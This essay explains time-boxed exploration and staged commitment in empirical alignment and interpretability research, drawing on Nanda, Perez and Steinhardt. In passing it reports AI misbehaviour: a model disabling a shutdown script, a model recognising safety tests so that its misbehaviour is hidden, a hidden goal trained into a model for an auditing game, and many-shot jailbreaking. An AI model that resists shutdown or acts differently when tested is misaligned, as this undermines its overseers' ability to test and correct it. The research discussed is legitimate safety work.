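# Time-boxed exploration and staged commitment in empirical alignment research

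## How an empirical alignment project runs, and where the advice to work in short cycles comes from

In time-boxed exploration, a research team works on a new idea for a short, fixed period, stops on the set date, and only then decides whether to continue. This is the first step in staged commitment, where a project receives people, time and computing power in stages, each depending on the results of the previous one. Mentors in empirical AI alignment recommend both practices to newcomers, especially in the subfield of mechanistic interpretability.

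Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models to learn how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Typical questions are whether a model's written reasoning matches what drives its answer, or whether users can persuade it to comply with requests it first refused. Much of this work relies only on a model's inputs and outputs.

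Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model works by examining the numbers inside it. These are the weights (or parameters), which training fixes, and the activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes a prompt. Anyone with a copy of the model can see all of these numbers, but nobody knows what they mean, as Neel Nanda said in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and much of the advice to work in short cycles comes from him.

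Experiments in this field vary enormously in the time and resources they need. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a quick one. A model solving a series of maths problems is told that it will be shut down before it has finished, and it sometimes disables the shutdown script. To investigate whether this showed a drive to survive, the team read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while it worked. They guessed that the model could not reconcile the instruction to finish with the instruction to allow shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model always complied. Editing a prompt and rerunning it takes minutes.

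An auditing game is at the other end of the range. Nanda described one to 80,000 Hours in which Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a language model, then had several teams with different tools compete to find it. Most teams succeeded, and the winner needed less than a day. But before anyone can start searching, researchers have to write the training data, train the model and check that it has learned the goal, and this preparation takes weeks.

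### Four techniques

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect whether they contain some piece of information. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a toy network of three neurons. Averaging the activations recorded when the subject is cats gives a direction in the space of possible activations, say (0.8, 0, 0.35). New activations that point the same way probably concern cats too. Nanda's team used probes on harmful requests that users had disguised to get past a model's refusals. The probes could still detect from the activations that the request was harmful, even when the model went on to help.

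Researchers use such a direction as a steering vector when they add it to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs, and watch how the behaviour changes. One way to compute the vector is to take the average activations on a few dozen happy prompts and subtract the average on as many sad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misbehaviour on its safety tests because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for that recognition, the misbehaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8 per cent, according to Google DeepMind.

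A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read these steps for clues to why the model did what it did, which they can do without access to its internals. The shutdown test began with researchers reading a chain of thought.

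### Nanda's four stages

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides a project into four stages and gives each of the last three a "north star", the one aim that should decide what to do next. Nanda had supervised more than twenty papers when he published it, and he offers the scheme as a mental model that has worked for him and others. The scheme comes from experience, and he has no data comparing projects run with and without it.

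Ideation means choosing a problem. This can take a long search, or no time if a mentor supplies the problem. Nanda advises people to rely on a mentor for their first project or two.

The aim of exploration is to gain information. The researcher has a topic but no hypothesis yet. Nanda's example is the question of what changes in a language model when its developers fine-tune it for chat, which is too vague for any single experiment to answer. So the researcher runs many small experiments, plots the data in different ways, investigates anything that looks odd, and keeps a file of the most interesting results to make connections between them easier to see. Speed matters more than polish, and most of the work is finding out which question to ask.

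The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and name the evidence that would count for or against it. Nanda's example, from the same topic, is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that closes the user's turn. The researcher now aims to convince themselves that the hypothesis is true or that it is false. Most of the work is questioning their own results by checking for bugs, testing whether a cruder method would do as well, and looking for other explanations of the pattern.

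In distillation, the researcher reduces what they now believe to a few claims, supports them with evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and writes them up as a paper or post. Persuading a sceptic is harder than convincing oneself, because the sceptic has not watched the experiments come in. Nanda usually tells his scholars to start distillation a month before a conference deadline, because writing reveals missing experiments. The project may also return to the understanding stage, or even to exploration, which he regards as normal.

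The part of the scheme that matters most for short cycles is Nanda's explanation of why junior researchers often get stuck early in a project. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says they believe they are testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. They therefore expect to have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel that they are failing when they have neither. He recommends having a set of standard ways to get to know a problem, trying many experiments that might teach something in the hope that one does, and asking often whether they are getting enough information per unit of time.

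If he is right, researchers can't tell from exploratory work itself when it has gone on too long. A negative result is a reason to stop testing a hypothesis, but exploration has no hypothesis to refute, and there is always another plot to make. The signal to stop has to come from outside the work, and the simplest one is a date in the calendar.

### Skills ordered by speed of feedback

Nanda also sorts research skills by how long people wait to find out whether they did well. Feedback comes within minutes or hours for writing experiment code, debugging it and interpreting a single result. It takes days for exploring without getting stuck and for writing up results. It takes weeks for choosing the next experiment, recognising a bad idea without first doing a whole project on it, and knowing when to continue and when to pivot (leave the current approach or project for another). Feedback is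 slowest for coming up with good research ideas, where it takes months.

He advises people to learn the skills in that order and to find ways around the ones that are slow to learn in the meantime, for instance by extending someone else's paper instead of coming up with a topic.

This ordering gives short cycles a second justification, as training. A newcomer who spends half a year on one project practises the decision to continue or pivot perhaps once, while one who works in two-week sprints makes it thirteen times over the same period. A newcomer who continues will find out whether that was wise, but one who pivots seldom will, because nobody finishes the abandoned project. If most of the thirteen decisions are pivots, the newcomer therefore learns more about persisting too long than about stopping too soon. A mentor who has watched similar projects succeed can make up for some of this,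 which may be one reason the advice so often comes with mentorship.

### Where the advice comes from

The emphasis on speed predates Nanda's stages and did not start in interpretability. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) is written for people who do highly experimental work on language models, and it explicitly excludes interpretability. Ethan Perez, who supervises projects inside and outside Anthropic, takes his principle from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt: "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". With language models, a researcher may be able to send one chat message from a phone and answer a question that a large training run would have answered much later. Perez estimates that choosing the quickest test can yield ten or more times as much information in the same time. He does not say how he arrived at the figure, so it is best read as an experienced guess.

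He turns the principle into a sequence of methods and advises moving to the next only when the current one is not enough. Researchers should start with 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, then add a few worked examples to the prompt, then as many labelled examples as will fit. Next, they should sample many answers and keep the best. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, comes after that. Reinforcement learning is the last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code. Early in a project, he wants prototypes that run in a day or less. Later, an experiment that researchers repeat often should finish in about 16 hours, so that they can start it in the evening, read the result in the morning and have the next one ready by night.

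Perez also publishes rough weights for judging the people he works with, giving 45 per cent to speed of implementation and 10 per cent to high-level direction. He puts more weight on execution for junior collaborators because he has often set the direction himself. The advice to work in short cycles assumes that someone experienced has already picked a question worth answering. It also assumes that the field has plenty left to find. One commenter on the post wrote that language models change so quickly that easy results are available in many areas, so a researcher who is stuck should usually look elsewhere.

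Perez sets no fixed stopping date in his tips. He thinks it fine to switch projects when returns diminish, and leaves the timing to judgment. He also differs from Nanda in expecting execution to take up the vast majority of a project. Nanda finds that interpretability researchers often spend more than half of theirs working out what is going on and what the plan should be. This difference makes sense because a researcher who wants a model to do something can usually tell whether it did, while one who wants to know what is happening inside a model may not know at first what an answer would look like. A time limit is therefore more useful to the second researcher.

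The April 2025 post on the four stages still set no time limits. In September 2025, Nanda turned the stages into a training plan for newcomers, who begin with throwaway projects of a few days and then move on to sprints. After each sprint, they deliberately decide whether to continue or pivot, and pivoting is the default.

Three months later his team at Google DeepMind recommended a version of the same rule, that researchers who follow their curiosity should set a time limit in advance and, when it ends, look for an objective test of whatever they think they have found. The advice followed a disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the field had hoped would help it reverse-engineer neural networks more or less completely. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and later judged that the first six months had taught it little about the question that had drawn it to the technique, which was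 whether sparse autoencoders could make any given activation readable. Its scores had improved, but it could not tell how much the improvement mattered.

The team bases its argument on two beliefs, and thinks either would justify part of the approach. The first is that research with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, even towards distant goals. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, may arrive within two to five years, which makes work that produces results by then especially valuable. People who expect a long wait can discard the second belief. The team supports the first mainly with its own record, which is limited evidence for a claim about research in general.

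Nanda's 2026 stream at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, again opened with five weeks of exploration before a smaller group went on, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list. Anthropic's interpretability team made a partly similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team had shifted from a long-term agenda of full understanding towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This shift concerns how soon research should produce results, not how long to explore an idea before dropping it, so a team can want results within a year and still allow two months of exploration.

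The disappointment behind the advice is open to dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence that networks are tangled, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models without a sparse autoencoder. If he is right, the ambitious programme may have struggled more because researchers misread that evidence than because they lacked short-term tests. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as finding it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

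The quickest experiments rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and they are becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. The shutdown test took so little time because the written reasoning contained the explanation. When it doesn't, researchers have to study the model's activations, and they will get fewer answers in two weeks. AI agents may save some of that time. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents to help with interpretability experiments, and reports that the agents still fall short in places. If agents come to handle the coding and debugging, the fast skills on Nanda's list will matter less, and a researcher's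 value will depend more on the slow ones, including deciding when to stop.

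## Staged commitment: what a cheap trial tells you before you invest months

Under staged commitment, each step of a project requires a larger investment than the last, and researchers don't commit to the next step in advance. If the early work turns up nothing, the project ends there, after days instead of months.

Someone who does six unrelated two-week projects in a row also works in short blocks, but each project ends after two weeks, however well it is going. This is a reasonable way to learn to run experiments, and Nanda has newcomers begin with throwaway projects for that reason. However, no idea gets enough time to become a paper.

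A team with a six-month plan may report its results honestly every Friday, but it has already committed the six months. After a bad report, the team discusses how to fix the project and rarely whether to continue it. A simple test of whether a project is staged is to ask what happens if nobody makes a decision on the reporting date. The six-month project would continue, whereas a staged project would stop because nobody had granted time for the next step.

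### From an afternoon to several months

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chat model infers how much its user knows about a subject and adjusts its explanations to match. At first she only needs to know whether this behaviour occurs, which she can check alone in an afternoon with a chat window. She asks the model the same twenty questions twice, once in a beginner's words and once in a specialist's, and compares the answers. If they don't differ, she has no reason to look for a cause inside the model.

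If they do differ, it is worth risking a few days' work. She generates several hundred prompts of each kind, runs them through a model whose activations she can read, and fits a linear probe to see whether the activations distinguish beginners from specialists. The code is rough, but nobody else will run it. At this point she wants an effect she can see in a plot, though it may still turn out to be a mistake.

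A sprint of one or two weeks lets her run more demanding tests. Specialists use technical words, so she checks whether a program that only counts such words does as well as the probe. She adds the probe's direction to the activations to see whether the explanations become more advanced, and she tests the probe on subjects she left out when fitting it. A colleague may spend an hour or two looking for errors. By the end she should know whether she believes the result.

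The full project begins only then. It takes several people months. They repeat the experiments on several models, some of them large. They also have to address any alternative explanation a hostile reader could think of and write code that strangers can run.

Google DeepMind similarly recommends that researchers start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and design something more complicated only if these fail.

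In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez describe how daily work changes as a project progresses. In "de-risk mode", researchers want to know as quickly as possible whether an idea is feasible. They work in notebooks, which run code in small pieces, and skip most documentation and code review. In "extended project mode", they move the code into a proper codebase, write tests and review each other's changes, because several people now depend on the code and a bug can mean repeating an expensive run. Rewriting the notebook code takes time, but it often exposes bugs, since notebooks let people run the pieces out of order.

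Many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests until the model obeys a new one, began as about 50 lines in a notebook. Perez spends roughly three quarters of his work in de-risk mode. This fits his view that execution takes up most of a project, because researchers can execute in a notebook too, and many projects stay in one for a long time. A team may instead start in extended project mode if it can't do anything without a lot of infrastructure, or if earlier work has already shown that the idea is feasible.

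In a comment on Hughes and Perez's post, Nanda wrote that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds, and that almost an entire project may stay in de-risk mode. Staging such work takes little time, but it is also easy to forget. A team that needs a lot of compute has to request it, which forces a decision, but an interpretability researcher with a notebook never has to ask, so a two-week trial can become a four-month project without anyone deciding that it should.

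### Testing a pattern again on fresh data

The standard of proof has to rise at each step because when people explore, they look at many things and follow up the ones that stand out, and some of those stand out by chance.

In an extreme case with invented numbers, a researcher has 50 answers from a model, half honest and half deceptive, and tests 40 unrelated measurements of the activations, none of which actually distinguishes the two. Each will classify about 25 answers correctly by chance, but the best of the 40 will typically get 32 or 33. If she had picked that measurement beforehand, a score of 33 would be decent evidence, since chance produces a score that high only about once in sixty attempts. But she tried 40 measurements, so a score that high is unsurprising, and the same measurement will get about 25 right on 50 new answers.

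She needs new answers to settle the matter. She chose the measurement because it did well on the original 50, so analysing those more carefully won't be enough.

Even real patterns tend to shrink on fresh data. If a measurement is right 60 per cent of the time, a researcher is most likely to notice it in a sample where it happens to be right 70 per cent of the time. A smaller effect in the second test is normal, so it is no reason to give up. She should worry if the effect disappears in a sample large enough to detect it.

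The new data must differ from the original in whatever could have produced the pattern by accident. In the example of beginners and specialists, the specialist prompts might all be longer. A probe that detected only length would then pass on any number of new prompts written the same way. To rule this out, the researcher needs prompts about other subjects and from another source, and preferably a second model.

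The usual precaution is to set some of the data aside at the start and not look at it. This works for the first check or two, but a researcher who keeps adjusting her method after checking it on the reserved data ends up fitting the method to that data too.

Nanda advises newcomers to track which results they had before they formulated a claim and which came afterwards, because a correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation of results they had already seen. He also tells them to be especially suspicious of exciting results. He argues that most true results are not exciting but a fair number of false ones are, so excitement should lower a researcher's confidence.

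A researcher needs to retest a pattern on fresh data before she uses it to justify spending more time or tells other people about it. If she retested every odd plot, she would never finish exploring. With a language model, the retest often takes no more than an afternoon.

### Ideas are hard to judge on paper

A randomised experiment suggests that experienced researchers are not very good at recognising good ideas by reading them, which is why trials are worth the time. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took research ideas that experts had already scored on paper, had other researchers carry them out, and then asked reviewers to score the results.

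The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as bias, factuality and safety. Human experts had written 19, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each of 43 researchers chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning where it came from. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews.

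| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, executed | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterward, although with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, a difference that was significant on all four measures.

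This comparison concerns ideas from a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. For staged commitment, the more important result, though a less prominent one, is that an idea's score on paper was a poor guide to its score after execution. This was true even of the human ideas, whose average stayed almost the same on three of the four measures. Among them, the correlation between the overall scores before and after execution was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For effectiveness it was 0.02. Among the AI ideas, the overall correlation was slightly negative, and for excitement it was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to do somewhat worse after execution.

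These correlations are rough. With 19 ideas, a measured value of 0.16 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and nearly 0.6. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, so even a perfect judge of ideas would not reach a correlation of 1. Judging ideas before trying them may well be useful, but it looks like a poor basis for committing three months.

The reviewers' comments help explain the mismatch. Many people who read a proposal scored it on the assumption that the method would work. One called an AI idea "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference" if the experiments succeeded, and added that everything depended on the results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they gave low scores to methods that barely improved on simple ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy use of computing power.

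Some flaws appear as soon as somebody starts work, long before they have spent a hundred hours on the project. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another for two datasets that lacked the information the experiment needed. In six of the AI ideas, the researchers replaced a proposed human-rater study with an automatic evaluation to save time and money. For one of these, the plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement score. The six changes don't explain the overall result, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

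A hundred hours is about two and a half weeks of full-time work, so the experiment in effect compared a judgment on paper with the outcome of a long sprint. Si and colleagues did not test whether a good sprint leads to a good full project, though anyone who relies on a trial has to assume that it does. They also forbade the changes that researchers normally make when a method disappoints, so an idea that scored badly might have done better if the researcher had been free to repair it.

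Evidence that trying things out improves the choice of projects has to come from outside alignment research. *Exploit or Explore?* is an economic study of structural biology laboratories, which decided day by day which projects to work on. Each project meant working out the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. In simulations where the laboratories did no exploring, their output and citations fell substantially. But a structural biologist knows whether an attempt has produced a structure, while after two weeks with a language model it can be much less clear whether anything has worked.

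### What a two-week trial is worth

A small calculation with invented figures shows how good a trial has to be to be worth running. Suppose one idea in five is good and a full project takes 12 weeks, the first two of which can serve as a trial. The trial looks promising for 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of poor ones.

A researcher who commits to every idea without testing it first finishes a project every 12 weeks, and one in five is good. She produces 0.2/12, or about 0.017, good projects a week.

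If she tries each idea first, a hundred ideas will give her 32 promising trials, 16 from the 20 good ideas and 16 from the 80 poor ones. She takes only those 32 on to a full project, so she runs an average of 3.125 trials for each project she completes. The trials take 6.25 weeks and finishing the project takes another ten, so each completed project takes 16.25 weeks. Half of the projects she completes are good, so her yield is 0.5/16.25, or 0.031 good projects a week, nearly twice as high as before. Over a year she finishes about three projects instead of four, but on average 1.6 of them are good instead of 0.9.

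Now suppose the trial looks promising for only 20 per cent of good ideas, the same as for poor ones. She needs five trials on average for each full project, so she spends ten weeks on trials and ten more on the project, and still only one project in five is good. The yield falls to 0.2/20, or 0.010 good projects per week. This is worse than having no trial, because she spends half her time on trials that only lead her to drop most ideas at random.

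With the other figures unchanged, the trial breaks even if 36 per cent of good ideas look promising in it, which is fairly easy to meet. A trial that almost every idea passes also does little harm. If 90 per cent of both good and poor ideas look promising, the yield is 0.016, about the same as with no trial. A trial does harm when it leads researchers to abandon good ideas after spending two weeks on them.

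Her gain from the trial also depends on what share of her ideas are good. If half are good, perhaps because a mentor suggests them, the trial raises the yield from 0.042 to 0.057, a little over a third. If nine in ten are good, the trial makes almost no difference. People who choose their own problems without much experience therefore have the most to gain from trials, while someone whose mentor gave them a sound problem has little reason to run one.

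Half of the ideas that pass the trial are still poor, and a retest on fresh data can remove some of them. Suppose the retest adds a week and again looks promising for 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of poor ones. Four in five of the remaining projects are then good. The yield rises only slightly, to 0.033, but the researcher completes about two projects a year instead of three and gets as many good ones. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic. If a bug made a poor idea look promising in the trial and she reuses the code, the idea will probably look promising again.

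Good projects per week is the right measure for someone with more ideas than time. If 20 of a hundred ideas are good, committing to every idea without a trial finishes all 20, while running trials first loses four of them. A researcher with only one idea she believes in, and a year to spend on it, has less reason to drop it after two bad weeks.

The calculation depends most on how often a good idea looks promising after two weeks, which nobody has measured for alignment research. This rate surely varies with the question, and it may be low for deep questions because they give little clear evidence at first. That is why some people object that short cycles favour shallow questions.

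### Which part to try first

A trial can only separate good ideas from poor ones if it tests the part that might fail. Spending two weeks just loading data and making plots doesn't do this, because those steps can go well even when the idea is poor.

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, worked out a rule for ordering the steps of a project. He used to do the easy parts first, then reach the hard part, meet an obstacle that ruined the whole plan, and have to throw the easy parts away as well. Starting with the hardest part is often better, but "hard" can mean that a step is likely to fail or that it takes a long time. A step that is likely to fail should come early, while a long one should come late because the researcher may never need to do it. Steinhardt therefore starts with the step that is most likely to fail per unit of time.

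Suppose a project has two steps, both of which must succeed. Step A takes one week and succeeds half the time. Step B takes six weeks and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who starts with A goes on to B only half the time, so she spends 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 weeks on average. If she starts with B, she spends 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 weeks on average. The order affects how long she expects to spend but not the project's chance of success, which is 45 per cent either way.

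In general, write *p* for a step's chance of success and *t* for the time it takes. Starting with A is cheaper when

*t*(A) + *p*(A) × *t*(B) < *t*(B) + *p*(B) × *t*(A),

which rearranges to

(1 − *p*(A)) / *t*(A) > (1 − *p*(B)) / *t*(B).

Each side is a step's chance of failure divided by its length. This ratio is 0.5 per week for A and about 0.017 per week for B. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring steps in a longer plan, so the researcher can sort all the steps by this ratio if they succeed or fail independently and she can do them in any order.

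This version applies when the researcher learns of a failure only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also considers failures that can show up at any moment, at a constant rate *λ*. The chance of getting through the step is then *p* = e^(−*λt*), so *λ* = ln(1/*p*)/*t*. She starts with the step that has the highest *λ*. *λ* is 0.69 per week for A and 0.018 per week for B, so A still comes first.

In close cases the two methods can disagree. Steinhardt compares an easy 30-minute task that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a hard four-hour task that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If failures appear only at the end, he should start with the easy task, which saves 24 minutes on average against 18 for the hard one. If failures can appear along the way, starting with the hard task is slightly better. He says both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice and nobody can estimate the probabilities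 well, so he sorts tasks into rough classes. Rough classes are enough for a case like A and B, where one rate is about thirty times the other.

He expects a larger gain from finding a quick way to learn whether a step will work before completing it. Suppose a project needs a large dataset and a model trained on it. Preparing the dataset takes a long time and seems like a necessary first step. But the researcher can find out in a day whether the dataset is suitable by downloading a few thousand examples, reading some of them and computing a few statistics.

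Another of his techniques is to replace a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers. If the whole system still fails, no legitimate version of that component will fix it. The researcher studying beginners and specialists could do something similar by telling the model outright that its user is a specialist. If its explanations stay the same, she has less reason to expect much from a subtle change to its activations.

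The two-week trial can therefore start with a later step of the plan. A team that wants to run an auditing game would normally begin by training a model to have a hidden goal, which takes weeks. If the team mainly doubts whether its search method works, it can first try the method on another group's released model that has a hidden property.

Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed. This is one person's account of his own work, much of it in mathematics and machine learning theory, so the arithmetic supports the rule better than his record does.

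He also treats a failed attempt as ruling out only one implementation of an approach, perhaps a thousandth of the possible ones. So he asks why it failed, to avoid other attempts that would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on a series of approaches that all had the same flaw, and later realised that he'd had evidence of it after a couple of weeks. He does not accept fading enthusiasm as proof that an idea is bad. When he feels pessimistic, he tries to show that the approach can't work, and if he can't show this, he often becomes more optimistic.

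A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* doubts that this works in deep learning. The commenter argues that abstract ideas about neural networks are hard, perhaps impossible, to refute, and that researchers learn little of general use from one failed attempt. They should try many different approaches quickly until one produces an insight that generalises. In mathematics, a counterexample can rule out an approach, but an experiment on a language model can fail because the idea is wrong or because the researcher used the wrong layer, used too few prompts or made a mistake in the code. If two weeks is often too short to tell which, trials will reject good ideas more often than the invented 20 per cent. By the same arithmetic, trials would still be worthwhile until they rejected 64 per cent of good ideas.

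## Time boxes and checkpoints: how long to explore, and how to decide at the end

A time box is a fixed period for exploring an idea, and a checkpoint is the point at its end when the researcher decides whether to continue, change her approach or stop. If she finds nothing in two weeks and drops the idea, the time box has worked as intended.

A deadline, like a time box, fixes a date, but somebody expects a finished product by then. A team that falls behind on a conference paper works late, leaves out an experiment or aims for the next conference. It seldom asks whether the paper is worth writing, because it decided that months earlier. People who are used to deadlines can easily treat the end of a time box as a deadline. A newcomer who thinks her mentor expects a positive result by that date has a reason to stop looking for mistakes as it approaches.

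At a hackathon, people work for a day or a weekend and then demonstrate what they built, often to judges. This rewards whatever looks good in a short demonstration, and most participants go home without deciding whether to continue their projects. They could turn the event into a time box by meeting the following week to decide.

### Limits from two hours to two weeks

Nanda's training plan sets time limits at several scales, so a newcomer can abandon an approach within hours and a project within days. His team at Google DeepMind later published rules for projects that start from curiosity.

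| When | What the researcher does | Whose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes | Looks for a faster way to learn as much | Nanda |
| After 2 hours without learning anything, in a first project of 1 to 5 days | Changes approach | Nanda |
| After 5 hours without learning anything, in a later project | Probably changes approach | Nanda |
| After 2 days without learning anything, in a later project | Seriously considers another project | Nanda |
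| At least every few days | Asks what the big idea is and which threads look promising | Google DeepMind |
| After a sprint of 1 to 2 weeks | Holds a post-mortem, then continues or pivots | Nanda |
| After about 2 weeks of exploration | Checks in, ideally with an outsider, and looks for an objective test | Google DeepMind |
| At the end of a single extension | Moves on if there is still no objective test | Google DeepMind |

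The limits measured in hours apply to approaches, so a researcher who reaches one can change her approach and keep her question. Suppose the researcher studying how a model treats beginners and specialists has spent the morning adjusting a probe and has learned nothing. She could read a few dozen of the model's answers instead. If she can't think of anything else to try, Nanda suggests setting a timer for five minutes and listing whatever she is curious about.

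The beginner's limit is shorter because five hours would use up most of a one-day project. Nanda thinks it is fine for a beginner to choose another problem after two or three failed approaches, which may take only four to six hours. In later projects, two eight-hour days leave room for about three five-hour approaches, so both limits allow roughly three attempts before the researcher questions the problem itself. Nanda also warns researchers against changing ideas so often that they never learn how to get unstuck.

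A researcher can stay within these short limits, learning something every two hours for a month as each plot explains an oddity in the one before, and still end up with nothing that matters to anyone else. For this reason, Google DeepMind has its researchers stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything interesting. Between these reviews, they can follow their curiosity without worrying about how they will test what they find.

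The team considers it essential to set the length of the time box in advance and to check in when the time is up. A researcher who sets the length as she goes will usually feel that the interesting result is only a few days away. Someone from outside the project can help because they aren't attached to it. Nanda similarly says that pressure to pivot is one of the most useful things a mentor provides.

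At the end of the box, the researchers look for a proxy task, an objective test that bears on their real goal. If they can't find one and still want to continue, they may extend the box once, to a fixed end date. The team doesn't say how long the extension should be. If it lasts as long as the original box, exploration without an objective test can take up to four weeks.

The team considers two weeks an ambitious target and expects the right length to depend on how much the experiments cost, how long they take, and how many people are involved.

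One project that the Google DeepMind team admires ignored these limits. Christina Lu, working with Jack Lindsey, began with a vague question about what "the Assistant" is, the character that a chat model plays. They tried things for a month or two without a definite goal, then noticed that the direction in which the activations varied most seemed to correspond to that character. They could then test, for example, whether pushing the model along that direction made it harder to trick into misbehaving. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for objective tests from the start.

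The DeepMind team gives two explanations for why Lindsey's group can worry less about time limits. The group is among the first to examine new frontier models, where there is a lot left to find, and its members are unusually good at recognising interesting threads. The DeepMind team doubts that many of its readers are in this position. But the example shows that a fixed limit can end a project just before it becomes productive, without the researchers ever finding out.

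### The post-mortem comes before the decision

After each sprint, Nanda has newcomers spend an hour or two on a post-mortem. They write down what they learned, which skills improved and what they would do differently before deciding whether to continue.

The post-mortem is about how the researcher worked, while the decision is about how to spend the next few weeks, and the answers can differ. She may have lost three days because she fitted a probe before reading her data. That is a lesson for the next sprint, but it is little evidence about whether the idea is good. She may also have worked efficiently and shown beyond reasonable doubt that the effect doesn't exist. If she doesn't separate the two questions, she is likely to continue projects she enjoyed and drop those that embarrassed her.

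Nanda also advises researchers to write down why they think an experiment is the right choice, and to check later whether they were right. The same habit could give researchers some of the feedback they otherwise lack when they pivot. A researcher who drops an idea can write down what she expects others would find by pursuing it. In a busy field, somebody may publish on the same question within a year, and she can compare the result with her prediction.

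### Pivot by default, or continue by choice

The default matters mainly when the evidence at a checkpoint is unclear, for example when two weeks have produced a few odd plots and no firm conclusion. These cases are probably common.

Nanda tells learners to pivot unless the project feels truly promising. Google DeepMind is more lenient when it answers the objection that time limits sacrifice breakthroughs. It says researchers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they consciously decide to. Still having ideas is an easy condition to meet, since an enthusiastic researcher nearly always has more. Elsewhere in the same document, the team says it aims to drop a direction if they see no signs of life after two weeks, meaning early results that make success noticeably more likely. Readers could therefore take either a strict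 rule or a loose one from the document.

When a trial gives no evidence either way, whether a researcher should continue or pivot depends on how often her ideas are good. In the earlier calculation's invented example, a full project takes ten more weeks after a two-week trial. If one in five of her ideas is good, spending those ten weeks on the current idea will produce 0.2 good projects on average. Spending them on new trials, and on the ideas that pass, will produce 0.31, so she should pivot. If half of her ideas are good, the figures are 0.5 and 0.57, and pivoting is still slightly better. If nine in ten are good, they are 0.9 and 0.77, and she should continue.

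The two choices are equally good when two-thirds of her ideas are good. This assumes she has plenty of other ideas and loses nothing by switching. In practice she loses working code, a cleaned dataset and some familiarity with the problem, so the threshold should be lower than two-thirds.

Pivoting by default therefore suits a learner who chooses her own topics, and Nanda tells newcomers to assume that they chose their first project badly. It also gives her more practice at starting projects. However, she may drop good ideas with weak early results so often that she comes to believe such ideas never work. Continuing by conscious choice suits a team with a record of choosing well, but the team may decide to continue every two weeks and reach the sixth month with nothing to show.

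Learners who are allowed to make an exception for projects that feel truly promising may misjudge which ones are. Nanda warns that novices often develop strong conviction about a research direction well before they can avoid being convinced by bad ones. Their feeling that a project is promising is therefore weak evidence, and a mentor's opinion should count for more. He doesn't think the mistake is a disaster, though, and says that pursuing such a conviction once or twice and finding out it was wrong can be instructive.

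### Switching too often

*An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020), which John Schulman wrote in 2017 for a fellowship programme at OpenAI, warns against switching problems too often. In his experience, researchers fail this way more often than by not switching enough. Google DeepMind, by contrast, believes that many researchers persist too long. Both claims come from people who have watched many projects, but neither is supported by a count of how often each error occurs.

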